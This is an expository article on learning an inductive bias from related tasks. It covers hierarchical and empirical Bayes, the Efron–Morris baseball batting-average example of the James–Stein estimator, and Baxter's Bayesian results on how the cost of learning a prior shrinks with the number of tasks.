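# Learning an inductive bias from related tasks: the Bayesian approach

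## Inductive bias, tasks and priors

A learning algorithm needs assumptions that its examples do not supply in order to generalise to new cases. These assumptions are called its inductive bias. Usually a human expert provides the bias, for instance by deciding which features of the input matter. Researchers in bias learning, also known as learning to learn or meta-learning, study whether the learner can acquire its bias from experience. After many related problems, it would have learned what solutions to such problems tend to look like, and it would need fewer examples for the next one. The Bayesian approach treats the problems as random draws from an unknown distribution, which the learner infers. Statisticians had used hierarchical methods of this kind for years before Jonathan Baxter turned them into a theory of learning to learn in 1996 and 1997.

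### Why a learner needs a bias

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, defines inductive bias as anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others, and states that learning is impossible without one. Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980. Suppose each input has three yes/no attributes, so there are eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them yes or no. A learner with no preference among these labellings sees the correct labels of five inputs. Eight labellings still fit, and for each unseen input, four give yes and four give no. After two more examples, two labellings remain, and they differ on the last input, so the learner has only memorised its data and still cannot predict the label it has not seen.

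Suppose the learner considers only six hypotheses, in which the label equals one of the three attributes or the opposite of one. If the input no-no-no has the label no and yes-no-no has the label yes, the only hypothesis that fits both examples is that the label equals the first attribute. These two examples therefore determine the labels of the other six inputs, whereas without the restriction even seven examples would not determine the label of the eighth.

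The restriction hurts the learner on problems that follow none of its six rules. More generally, David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* that the term "optimal learner" is meaningless unless one specifies which problems the learner will face.

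There are two usual ways to write down a bias. One is a hypothesis space, the set of functions from which the learner may choose. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) explains that this space is difficult to choose because it has to be large enough to contain a solution but small enough that the learner can find it from a reasonable number of examples. If the space contains no good solution, no amount of data will help.

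The other way is a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data from the task. In the same toy problem, a prior could give each of the six simple rules a probability of 15% and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other 250 labellings. After the same two examples, the "first attribute" rule has about 86% of the probability, and the learner predicts yes for the input yes-yes-no with about 93% confidence. If a third example contradicts the rule, this learner is back to guessing on inputs it hasn't seen, but it can still learn from more examples. The restricted learner has no hypothesis left, because restricting the hypothesis space is roughly the same as giving the excluded labellings a prior probability of zero.

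### Tasks and environments

A task is one learning problem, represented by the probability distribution that generates its examples. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter from 1998, points out that the best possible bias for a single task is the one that already solves it, so finding the bias is the same as solving the task. Learning a bias is a separate problem only when one bias has to serve many tasks.

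Baxter therefore places the learner in an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. In handwritten character recognition, for example, "distinguish A from all other characters" is one task and "distinguish B from all other characters" is another. A preprocessing step that undoes small rotations and shifts helps with all of these tasks. The learner receives m examples of each of n training tasks, so its data form a table with n rows and m columns.

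A learner that infers its bias from related tasks still has to start with a family of candidate biases. Baxter calls this assumption a hyper-bias and argues that it can be much weaker than a bias. For example, assuming that a small set of useful features exists is far easier than finding them. If the environment has no such set, any features the learner chooses will work poorly.

Binz and colleagues give an example simple enough to compute by hand. A biologist measures specimens of a newly discovered insect species and wants to predict the length of the next one. Lengths within a species follow a normal distribution around the species mean, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The mean lengths of all species follow another normal distribution, centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Each species is a task, and the distribution of mean lengths across species corresponds to the environment.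 Binz and colleagues assume the values 10 and 3, whereas in bias learning the biologist would have to work them out from other species.

### The three levels of the model

The hierarchical model describes the data by three steps of sampling:

1. Draw a prior π from a hyperprior p(π), a distribution over possible priors.
2. Draw n tasks θ₁, …, θₙ independently from the prior p(θ | π).
3. For each task θᵢ, draw m examples zᵢ₁, …, zᵢₘ independently from p(z | θᵢ).

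For the insects, π is the pair (10, 3), θᵢ is the mean length of species i, and zᵢⱼ is the length of its j-th specimen. The components of π are the hyperparameters, which all tasks share, while each task has its own θᵢ.

In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, a paper from 1996, Baxter (2019) assumes that the environment has one true prior and calls it objective because every new task is a sample from it. The hyperprior is subjective, since it expresses the learner's uncertainty about which prior is the true one. So step 1 describes what the learner believes, and steps 2 and 3 describe how the world produces data.

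Within one task, and with π fixed, Bayes' rule reads

p(θ | z) = p(z | θ) p(θ | π) / p(z | π),

where z stands for the m examples of the task and the denominator is the numerator integrated over all θ. Suppose the biologist has found three specimens, of 16, 12 and 15 cm. Their average is 14.3 cm. The posterior for the species mean centres on 13.8 cm, because the prior pulls the estimate a little towards 10. To forecast the next specimen, the biologist averages over all possible species means in proportion to their posterior probability. This is the posterior predictive distribution, here a normal distribution around 13.8 cm with a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. Had there been only the 16 cm specimen, the forecast would have centred on 14.2 cm, a pull of 1.8 cm. The less data a task has, the more its prior matters.

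John Aitchison proved in 1975 that no forecast has a higher expected log-probability than the posterior predictive, when averaged over tasks drawn from the prior and data drawn from those tasks. The guarantee assumes that the tasks come from the prior used in the calculation, so a biologist whose prior has the wrong centre or spread loses it for the species they actually encounter.

Bayes' rule applies again one level up. If the learner could see the task parameters themselves, it would compute

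p(π | θ₁, …, θₙ) ∝ p(π) p(θ₁ | π) ⋯ p(θₙ | π).

Baxter starts with this version and admits in a footnote that direct access to the parameters is a fiction. Real learners see only examples, so they have to integrate the parameters out:

p(π | data) ∝ p(π) ∏ᵢ ∫ p(zᵢ₁ | θ) ⋯ p(zᵢₘ | θ) p(θ | π) dθ.

Each factor in the product is the probability of one task's data under the prior π, averaged over the possible tasks. The result is the hyperposterior, the learner's distribution over priors after seeing the training tasks.

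Once π is fixed, the tasks are independent, so a biologist who already knew the numbers 10 and 3 would learn nothing about beetles of one species by measuring another. Data from one task helps with another only because the learner does not know the prior. Baxter's formulas also show that learning several tasks together has no advantage over learning them separately when the true prior is known.

### Averaging over priors, or choosing one

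A learner can use the training tasks in two ways. Hierarchical Bayes keeps the whole hyperposterior and averages over it, so that the prior for a new task becomes

p(θ | data) = ∫ p(θ | π) p(π | data) dπ.

Empirical Bayes picks a single value of π, often the one that makes the training data most probable, and then treats it as certain.

Hierarchical Bayes accounts for uncertainty about the prior's parameters, which empirical Bayes ignores. Suppose the biologist knows that species means have a standard deviation of 3 cm but has no prior opinion about where they centre, and knows the exact means of four species. Empirical Bayes takes the average of the four means as the centre and predicts the mean of a fifth species with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Hierarchical Bayes adds the uncertainty about the centre, which gives a standard deviation of 3.35 cm. With a hundred species the hierarchical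 figure is 3.01 cm, and the choice hardly matters. Empirical Bayes is usually simpler to compute, but it is overconfident when the number of tasks is small.

### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Baxter measures the value of a good prior in bits, which takes two definitions from information theory. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −∑ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average amount of information needed to identify a draw from p. A uniform prior over the 256 labellings of the toy problem has an entropy of 8 bits; a uniform prior over the six simple rules has an entropy of 2.6 bits. A learner who holds the second prior, in an environment that really consists of those six rules, has about a third as much left to find out about each task.

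The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares a true distribution p with a distribution q that the learner uses in its place:

D(p ‖ q) = ∑ p(x) log₂ ( p(x) / q(x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected number of extra bits, to within one bit, needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. If the true prior is uniform over the six rules and the learner's prior is uniform over all 256 labellings, the divergence is 8 − 2.6 = 5.4 bits per task. For the earlier hedged prior, which puts 15% on each rule, it is only 0.15 bits. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and infinite when q gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under p. Swapping p and q generally changes its value. The same formula measures the quality of forecasts, with the true distribution of the next example as p and the posterior predictive as q.

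### Which tasks count towards the score

Multi-task learning, transfer learning and meta-learning all carry information from one task to another. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), writers often confuse them, mainly because the terms lack clear definitions. The clearest way to distinguish them is by the tasks used to evaluate the learner.

Multi-task learning trains a learner on several tasks together and evaluates it on those same tasks. Caruana trained a neural network to choose a steering direction from a simulated strip of road image and to predict eight other quantities, such as the positions of the road's edges and the brightness of its surface. All nine outputs shared one hidden layer. The network's steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained on the same images for steering alone. Six of the nine tasks improved by a statistically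 significant margin over their best single-task networks, and the other three barely changed.

Transfer learning has one named target task. Experience with a source task is meant to make learning the target faster, more accurate or possible with less data. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the prior comes from ordinary training on the source, with no objective that refers to later learning. In practice, the boundary between transfer learning and multi-task learning is blurry. Caruana also predicted the risk that pneumonia poses to a patient, using laboratory results as extra outputs, but only the risk prediction was of interest. Baxter therefore classifies Caruana's method as a way to improve performance on a fixed reference task.

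Meta-learning is evaluated on tasks the learner has not seen. Thrun and Pratt (1998) introduced a collection of early work under the field's older name, *Learning to Learn*. In a typical experiment from the same year, Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of distance between images on 400 Japanese characters, then kept it fixed while the system learned 2,600 new ones. The aim is to minimise the transfer risk, which *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018) uses as its objective. This is the learner's expected error on further examples of a new task after it has trained on m examples with the acquired bias, averaged over draws of the task from the environment and of the m examples. Besides priors, Binz and colleagues list learning rates, the initial weights of a network and entire learning algorithms as things a system can meta-learn.

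Baxter sees a substantive difference between bias learning proper, which concerns future tasks, and adjusting a bias to suit a fixed set of tasks, which he regards as just ordinary learning in a richer hypothesis space.

A single hierarchical model can be used for multi-task learning, transfer and meta-learning, because its posterior p(π, θ₁, …, θₙ | data) covers both the hyperparameters π and the parameters θᵢ of every training task. For example, a biologist with specimens from twenty species can use the posterior to estimate the parameters for all twenty, which is multi-task learning. If one rare species has only three specimens, the data on the other nineteen species improve its estimate, which is transfer. The marginal posterior of π also supplies a prior for an undiscovered species, which is meta-learning.

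That last use depends on the approach's central assumption that the training tasks and the new tasks are independent draws from one environment. In symbols, θ₁, …, θₙ and the new θₙ₊₁ are all drawn independently from p(θ | π) with the same π. The twenty species in the notebook and the twenty-first must come from the same pool, and the pool must not change in between. Nor can anyone have picked the twenty for being easy to catch, if how easy a species is to catch is related to its size.

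## Eighteen batting averages: estimating a prior from the tasks themselves

In the insect example, the biologist already knew the centre and spread of the species means. A learner that has only examples must estimate both. Herbert Robbins named this approach empirical Bayes in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956).

For some problems, Robbins showed, a statistician can skip the prior and estimate the Bayes rule directly. Suppose an insurer has records of many drivers, and each driver's yearly number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Robbins's estimate of the underlying accident rate of a driver with x accidents is

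(x + 1) × (number of drivers with x + 1 accidents) / (number of drivers with x accidents).

If 800 drivers had no accident and 160 had one, the formula estimates 160/800 = 0.2 accidents a year for an accident-free driver, compared with zero from that driver's record alone. As the number of drivers grows, the formula approaches the Bayes estimate whatever the shape of the prior. But it needs many drivers at each accident count. With only a few tasks, it is more practical to assume a normal prior and estimate its mean and variance.

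### The data

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, estimated a prior from the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players. They retold the example in *Scientific American* in 1977. A batting average is hits divided by at-bats, the attempts that count towards it. Efron and Morris took each player's average after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season and predicted his average for the rest of the season. Each player is a task, so there are n = 18 tasks with m = 45 observations each, and the unknown parameter θᵢ is player i's true chance of a hit.

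Efron and Morris wanted one unusually good hitter in the sample as a hard case for the method, and picked Roberto Clemente, who had 45 at-bats by late April. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on that date or a week later. They say they chose their examples expecting the method to work well, so the data are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

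### From the known prior to the estimated one

Write xᵢ for player i's average after 45 at-bats. The model has two normal distributions:

- xᵢ given θᵢ has mean θᵢ and variance s² (luck in 45 at-bats);
- θᵢ has mean μ and variance t² (differences in ability).

The hyperparameters are μ and t². If they are known, Bayes' rule weights the player's own average and the prior mean by the inverses of their variances, so the posterior mean is

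(xᵢ/s² + μ/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²) = μ + (1 − B)(xᵢ − μ), where B = s²/(s² + t²).

The estimate moves a fraction B of the way from the player's observed average to the prior mean. B is close to 1 when the observed averages differ mostly because of luck, and close to 0 when they differ mostly because of ability. The posterior variance is (1 − B)s².

To estimate μ and t², the learner averages over the unknown abilities. Each observed average xᵢ is a player's ability plus independent luck, so the xᵢ are normal with mean μ and variance s² + t². This marginal distribution involves only quantities the learner can observe or estimate.

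The mean of the 18 early averages, x̄ = .265, is the estimate of μ. The binomial formula gives the variance due to luck as s² = 0.265 × 0.735/45 = 0.00433, a standard deviation of .066. The squared deviations of the 18 averages from x̄ sum to S = 0.0824. If all the players had equal ability, the expected sum from luck alone would be 17 × 0.00433 = 0.0736, so most of the spread in the early averages is probably luck.

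The formula for B contains 1/(s² + t²). The quantity (n − 3)/S is an unbiased estimate of it, because S/(s² + t²) has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose reciprocal averages 1/(n − 3). Therefore

B̂ = (n − 3)s²/S = 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.79,

which corresponds to a prior standard deviation t of about .034. Substituting x̄ and B̂ into the posterior mean gives the James–Stein estimator:

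θ̂ᵢ = x̄ + (1 − B̂)(xᵢ − x̄) = .265 + 0.21 (xᵢ − .265).

James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), moved the estimates towards a point fixed in advance and used n − 2 instead of n − 3. Dennis Lindley suggested moving them towards the group average instead. If B̂ exceeds 1, it is better to set it to 1, because the estimates would otherwise overshoot the group average.

Clemente's early average was .400, so his estimate is .265 + 0.21 × .135, or about .294. Thurman Munson started at .178, so his is .265 − 0.21 × .087, or about .247. The table lists these two and three other players, with figures from Efron's later chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*.

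| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

Over all 18 players, the squared errors total 0.076 for the unpooled averages and 0.021 for the James–Stein estimates, or 28% as much. Efron and Morris ran the calculation on a transformed scale on which luck has a variance close to 1 for every player. Their totals were 17.56 and 5.01, and the pooled estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. The later averages still contain some luck, which adds to the errors of both methods.

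Predicting .265 for everyone would have given a total of 0.024. So most of the improvement came from learning the centre of the prior, and the players' own records added only a little.

### The price of not knowing the prior

With the true μ and t², the expected squared error per player is (1 − B)s². A learner who estimates them does worse by the average squared distance between its estimate and the Bayes estimate. (The error of the Bayes estimate is uncorrelated with anything computed from the data, so the two errors simply add.) For player i, the difference between the estimates is

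(B − B̂)(xᵢ − x̄) + B(x̄ − μ).

Squaring this and adding over the players gives (B − B̂)²S + nB²(x̄ − μ)², since the deviations from x̄ sum to zero. The second term has expected value Bs², because x̄ has variance (s² + t²)/n. Expanding the first term with B̂ = (n − 3)s²/S gives

(n − 3)²s⁴/S − 2B(n − 3)s² + B²S.

Its expected value is Bs² × [(n − 3) − 2(n − 3) + (n − 1)] = 2Bs². The two terms sum to 3Bs², or 3Bs²/n per task. If the prior mean is known, only the term from estimating the variance remains, which is 2Bs²/n per task.

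For the baseball figures, taking the estimated B as the true one, the expected squared errors per player are:

| Method | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own average | 0.00433 | .066 |
| Prior mean and variance estimated | 0.00149 | .039 |
| Prior mean known, variance estimated | 0.00130 | .036 |
| Prior fully known | 0.00092 | .030 |

With 18 players, estimating the whole prior raises the expected squared error by 62% over the Bayes rule, but the error is still only about a third of the unpooled error. With 180 players, the increase would be 6%. Baxter later derived the overhead of learning priors in general, which also shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

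The formula also implies that pooling helps only with at least four tasks, or three if the prior mean is known. Knowing the prior would reduce the expected squared error per task by Bs² compared with using the player's own average. Estimating it from n tasks loses 3Bs²/n of that reduction, which leaves a net gain of Bs²(1 − 3/n).

### A nineteenth player

Estimating the eighteen batting averages together is multi-task learning. The calculation also produces an estimated prior, which is normal with mean .265 and standard deviation .034. Applying this prior to a nineteenth player from the same environment is meta-learning.

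The new player can have any number of at-bats, because s² can be recalculated to match. If he is batting .400 after 10 at-bats, luck has a variance of 0.0195, B is 0.94 and the estimate is .273. If he is still batting .400 after 45 at-bats, the estimate is .294, the same as Clemente's, and after 400 it is .360.

Efron and Morris applied the same adjustment to data from El Salvador, where 5,171 people in 36 cities were tested for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. The city with the highest rate had 29% more positive tests than expected for its age distribution, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The method reduced its estimate to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest rate had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points. Its estimate fell only to 19%, so it now ranked above the first city.

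A nineteenth player with 45 at-bats gains slightly less than the original 18, because the prior was estimated without his record. Not knowing the prior adds 3Bs²(n − 1)/(n(n − 5)), or 0.00074, to his expected squared error, compared with 0.00057 for each of the original players. His expected squared error is therefore 0.00166, still far below the 0.00433 for his raw batting average.

Empirical Bayes is again overconfident. If the estimated prior were exactly right, a nineteenth player who started at .400 would have a 95% interval of .294 ± .059. Efron's chapter gives a correction for the error in B̂, which adds

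(2/(n − 2)) × [B̂(x − μ)]²

to the posterior variance when the prior mean is known. For this player it widens the interval to ± .095. For a player who started at exactly .265 it changes nothing, because the estimate is then the same for every value of B. Hierarchical Bayes gives exactly this correction if the hyperprior is flat over all positive values of s² + t². Such a hyperprior is formally impossible, since s² + t² cannot be smaller than s², but it shows that averaging over priors matters most for unusual tasks.

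### Pooling quantities that have nothing in common

The derivation assumed that the abilities came from a common normal prior, but the advantage over unpooled averages does not depend on this. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Stein (1956) proved that, for three or more normal means with known variance, some estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the observed values, whatever the true means are. The formula that James and Stein published five years later is one such estimator. The quantities can even be unrelated, such as a player's ability, the weight of a parcel and the rainfall in a town, provided they are rescaled so that their measurement errors have the same variance.

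This seems paradoxical because the parcel contains no information about the rainfall. But noise spreads measurements out. Around any fixed point c,

expected Σ(xᵢ − c)² = Σ(θᵢ − c)² + ns².

As a group, the observed values therefore tend to lie farther from c than the true values do, and moving them towards c by the right amount reduces the total error. The spread of the observed values indicates how far to move them. With only one or two quantities, the spread is too unreliable for this, and Stein proved that no estimator then has a lower expected total error than the raw values for all possible true values.

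The theorem guarantees an improvement, but the improvement may be too small to be useful. If the true values really come from a common normal distribution, the estimator with an estimated mean removes a fraction B(1 − 3/n) of the unpooled error on average. For the batting averages that is about 66%. If the true values were spread ten times as widely as the noise, B would be about 0.01, and pooling 18 of them would remove less than 1% of the error. James and Stein show the same dependence without assuming a prior. With n quantities and a noise variance of 1, the total expected error of their estimator is 2 when all the true values lie at the chosen point, and rises towards n as they move away from it. In this setting, tasks are related when their parameters lie close together compared with the noise.

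Adding a badly chosen task weakens the method for the others too. Suppose a basketball player who made 70% of 45 free throws joins the 18 batters. The observed spread grows so much that B̂ falls from 0.79 to about 0.27, and the batters lose most of the benefit of pooling. The prediction for the free-throw shooter falls to about 59%, because the method treats some of the difference between his success rate and the batters' as luck.

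### When an unusual task does worse

Stein's guarantee covers only the total error. He pointed out that other unknown means cannot make it easier to estimate one particular mean, so the reduction in total error must come with larger errors for some means.

Consider a player whose true average lies at a distance d from the group mean. With B held fixed, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is

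(1 − B)²s² + B²d²,

where the first term is the remaining luck and the second is the bias from moving towards the group. This exceeds the s² of the unpooled average when d is greater than s√((2 − B)/B), which is .082 for these data. Clemente's average for the rest of the season was .081 above the group mean, almost exactly at the break-even point. His own early average missed it by .054 and the James–Stein estimate by .052, while on Efron and Morris's transformed scale the pooled estimate was slightly worse. Clemente's lucky start concealed most of the harm. Had he begun at .346, the method would have predicted .282. For a true .400 hitter, the expected squared error would be more than two and a half times that of his own average.

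In a simulation in Efron's chapter, nine of ten true means lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Pooling towards zero reduced the average squared error of all nine but raised that of the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. The total still fell from 10.12 to 8.13. Stein calculated that with n tasks, the squared error of a single outlier can reach about n/4 times the noise variance. For the 18 players, Efron and Morris put the maximum at 4.6 times.

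Their remedy is to limit how far an estimate may move from the player's own average. With a limit of one standard deviation, .066, Clemente's estimate becomes .334 instead of .294, and according to Efron's chapter the group loses only about 10% of the benefit of pooling. A stricter limit caps the worst expected error at 1.52 times the noise variance. It raises Clemente's estimate to .351 but lowers Munson's from .244 to .218, and Munson went on to bat .316. He needed a large correction because his start had been unlucky, but 45 at-bats aren't enough to tell an unlucky player from a truly exceptional one.

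Efron and Morris could have used earlier seasons to make that distinction, and they already knew from those seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter. The model left this knowledge out by giving all 18 players the same prior mean. Efron's chapter includes such information by letting the prior mean depend on a known characteristic of each case, such as age, so the estimates move towards a regression line instead of a single average. If the characteristic were a player's record in earlier years, Clemente's estimate would move towards the average for hitters with similar records.

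## Baxter's Bayesian model of learning to learn

Efron and Morris assumed a normal prior, so they had only two numbers to estimate, and 18 players were enough to estimate them fairly well. Most learning problems need a richer prior. A prior for recognising faces has to express which properties of an image distinguish one person from another, which can take thousands of numbers. In 1996 and 1997 Baxter worked out how the difficulty of learning such a prior depends on the number of tasks, the number of examples of each task and the size of the family of priors that the learner considers.

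### The environment as an objective prior

Baxter's example is face recognition. One task is to decide whether an image shows Mary, and another is to recognise someone else. The environment covers all such tasks and gives probability zero to unrelated problems such as classifying spoken words.

Baxter calls this environment the objective prior. It describes how often each task occurs in the world, and anyone can sample from it by picking another person to recognise.

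The learner does not know the objective prior, so it starts with a family of candidates p(θ | π). Baxter assumes that one of them, π*, is the true one. For faces, the family could express the assumption that one small set of image features is enough to recognise everybody. Each candidate corresponds to one such set, and the learner spreads its hyperprior over all the candidates. As it learns to recognise more people, the hyperposterior concentrates on the candidates whose features work.

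### Exchangeable tasks

One may doubt that any real mechanism draws the tasks at random, since nobody hands out faces to recognise by lottery. A subjective reading of the model does without such a mechanism. It only requires that the learner regard the tasks as exchangeable, which means that it gives a sequence of tasks the same probability in whatever order they come. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved, for sequences of yes/no events, that anyone who holds this view about sequences of every length must have beliefs of the form

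p(θ₁, …, θₙ) = ∫ p(θ₁ | π) ⋯ p(θₙ | π) p(π) dπ.

Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to much more general quantities in 1955. The right-hand side is the hierarchical model, in which we draw independently from a prior but are uncertain which prior it is.

Suppose each task is either easy or hard, and a learner that has seen k easy tasks out of n gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being easy. For two tasks, the orders easy–hard and hard–easy then each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Without specifying a prior, the learner makes exactly the same forecasts as someone who assumes that each task is easy with an unknown probability π and puts a flat hyperprior on π.

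De Finetti's theorem requires an exchangeable sequence of tasks that could continue indefinitely. If the tasks are to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet, and each comes up once in random order, they are exchangeable but the sequence has to end. A learner who has just had "recognise A" knows that it will not come up again, whereas no mixture of independent draws could rule out repeats. Exchangeability itself fails if the tasks change over time, or if the learner knows something that sets one task apart, as Efron and Morris did about Clemente.

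The theorem also leaves the family of priors unrestricted, so π may stand for any distribution over tasks. Baxter's results depend on the family having a limited number of dimensions, which is a further assumption under either reading.

Expected loss means different things on the two readings. On the subjective reading, it is the loss the learner itself expects. On Baxter's objective reading, the tasks come from π* whatever the learner believes, so the learner can be wrong about the prior, and we can ask how much this increases its expected loss.

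### The information needed to describe a task

Baxter's first result is about a learner that observes the task parameters directly. If the set of possible tasks is discrete, a finite code can identify each one. Baxter then measures a task by the average number of bits the learner needs to record it, using the code that best fits the learner's beliefs.

A learner that knows the true prior π* needs H(π*) bits to record each task, where H(π*) is the entropy of that prior. The tasks are independent once the prior is fixed, so recording n tasks together takes nH(π*) bits, the same as recording them separately.

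If the learner does not know π*, it has to base its code on the mixture in de Finetti's formula. The extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the n tasks and this mixture. Baxter shows that for large n the total per task is approximately

H(π*) + (d/2) (log n)/n,

where d is the local dimension of the family of priors around π*. Baxter writes this as a + b(log n)/n, with a for the entropy and b for half the local dimension.

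The local dimension measures how much hyperprior probability lies close to the true prior. Let P(ε) be the hyperprior probability of all candidates within a distance ε of π*. Then

d = lim log P(ε) / log ε as ε → 0,

so P(ε) shrinks like εᵈ, and halving the distance divides the probability by 2ᵈ. A suitable distance is the Hellinger distance, whose square is roughly proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence when two priors are close. In a smooth family with a continuous, positive hyperprior, d is simply the number of parameters. It is 2 for normal priors with unknown mean and variance, and 0 if the learner has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one.

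The upper half of the proof considers only the candidates near π*. The mixture averages over the whole family, so the probability it gives to the n tasks is at least the part contributed by candidates within ε of the truth. This restriction costs at most −log P(ε), or about d log(1/ε). Using a nearby prior in place of the true one costs roughly another ε² per task. The total extra cost is therefore at most about

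d log(1/ε) + nε².

Setting ε = 1/√n gives (d/2) log n plus a constant, and dividing by n gives the extra cost per task.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. n tasks are not enough to distinguish two priors that are much closer than 1/√n. The family contains about n^(d/2) distinguishable priors, so identifying the true one takes a code of length about (d/2) log n. A code can be shorter for a few priors only if it is longer for others.

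The toy problem with three yes/no attributes shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all tasks follow the rule that the label equals the first attribute, and each of the other five simple rules accounts for 10%. The entropy of this prior is 2.16 bits. A learner with a flat hyperprior over all ways of dividing the probability among the six rules has five numbers to learn. If it records each task separately, it treats the rules as equally likely and needs 2.58 bits per task. If it records 100 tasks together, it needs about 2.25 bits per task, so the excess from not knowing the prior falls from 0.42 to 0.09 bits. The term (d/2)(log₂ n)/n gives 0.17 bits, almost twice the true excess, because it leaves out a constant that still matters at n = 100.

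### Learning from examples

Baxter's second result covers the realistic case, in which the learner sees only examples. The learner has m examples of each of n tasks and predicts one more example of each. Its loss on a task is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of that example and the learner's posterior predictive distribution.

Baxter assumes that *a* of a task's parameters are specific to that task and the other *b* are the same for every task in the environment. Here *a* and *b* are parameter counts, not the entropy and half-dimension of the first formula.

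The learner has na + b unknown numbers to work out. Arrange the data in m rounds, each with one example of every task. Given the unknown numbers, the rounds are independent. For a smooth model with k parameters, Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron had shown in 1990 that the total loss over m rounds is about (k/2) log m, with logarithms to base e and the loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). An additional round adds about k/2m. With k = na + b, and after dividing by the number of tasks, the loss per task is

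(1/2m)(a + b/n).

A learner that treats each task separately has n = 1 and loses (1/2m)(a + b). A learner that knows the true prior, and therefore the b shared numbers, loses a/2m.

In the insect species example, with a flat prior for the mean length and a known spread within the species, the expected loss after m specimens is exactly ½ log(1 + 1/m). For large m this is close to 1/(2m), as the formula gives for a single parameter. Baxter's 1998 chapter gives the loss for a single task with d parameters as d/m, but this must be a slip, because the chapter's own formula for the total loss implies d/(2m).

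The chapter states its theorem for the total loss, (log m / 2)(a + b/n) per task, because the loss at a single step is hard to analyse. The formula for the loss on the next example follows if the loss declines smoothly. Baxter's other model, in which the learner chooses a hypothesis space instead of a prior, also gives a + b/n, but only as an upper bound on the number of examples needed. The Bayesian result gives the actual rate, so it can support the conclusion that learning tasks together is better than learning them separately.

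### A network with 1,010 shared weights

For example, a neural network might have 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output unit per task. In face recognition, the hidden units would compute features of the image, and each person's output unit would use them to compute the probability that the image shows that person. Each hidden unit has 100 weights and a bias, so the shared part has b = 10 × 101 = 1,010 parameters. Each output unit has 10 weights and a bias, so a = 11. With m = 10,000 examples per task, the formula gives the following losses.

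| Number of tasks | Loss per task (nats) | Examples a task would need on its own for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.0056 | 91,000 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 484,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00060 | 850,000 |
| Hidden weights known | 0.00055 | 928,000 |

If the true chance that an image shows Mary is 50%, a loss of 0.051 nats corresponds to a forecast that is off by about 16 percentage points, and a loss of 0.0011 nats to one that is off by about 2 points. Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred tasks. At n = 92, each task's share of the loss from learning the hidden weights equals the loss from learning its own output weights, so adding more tasks can at most halve the total loss per task.

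It may seem odd to call the hidden weights hyperparameters, since they are ordinary parameters of the network. The reason is the form of the true prior. All tasks in the environment use the same features, so every draw from the prior has the same hidden weights, and only the output weights vary. Baxter writes such a prior as a point mass on one setting of the hidden weights multiplied by a continuous density over the output weights:

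p(θ | π) = δ(hidden weights − π) × g(output weights | π).

The learner does not know where the point mass lies, so its uncertainty about the prior is uncertainty about the hidden weights. Learning the prior therefore means learning the features.

Sharing helps most when b is much larger than a, that is, when a few features are enough for each task but the learner has little idea which ones. If the tasks have no parameters in common, b is 0 and the formula gives the same loss for any number of tasks.

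### What happens when the assumptions fail

Baxter assumes that the true prior belongs to the family. For the network, this means that a single setting of the hidden weights serves every task perfectly. Suppose instead that the best shared features cost each task a further e nats per example, while a network of its own could fit each task exactly. More tasks and more examples do not reduce e. Learning the tasks together is then better only if e is smaller than what the learner saves by sharing,

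(b/2m)(1 − 1/n).

With 100 tasks, this is 0.05 nats at 10,000 examples per task and 0.0005 nats at a million, so the features have to fit more exactly as the amount of data per task grows.

The formula also assumes that m is large while n stays fixed, so it does not apply to a single task in the example network at m = 100, where there are 1,021 parameters and only 100 examples. It gives a loss of 5.1 nats in that case, although a learner that always answers "50%" never loses more than 0.69 nats.

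The baseball players have similar abilities but share no parameter exactly, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula predicts no benefit from pooling their batting averages. This is correct in the limit of large m, because a player's own record eventually outweighs any smooth prior. For the insects, knowing that species means have a standard deviation of 3 cm around 10 cm lowers the expected loss after one specimen by 24%, from 0.35 to 0.26 nats. After 100 specimens, it lowers the loss by only 0.4%. Efron and Morris's improvement came from having little data per task, a case that Baxter's limit leaves out.

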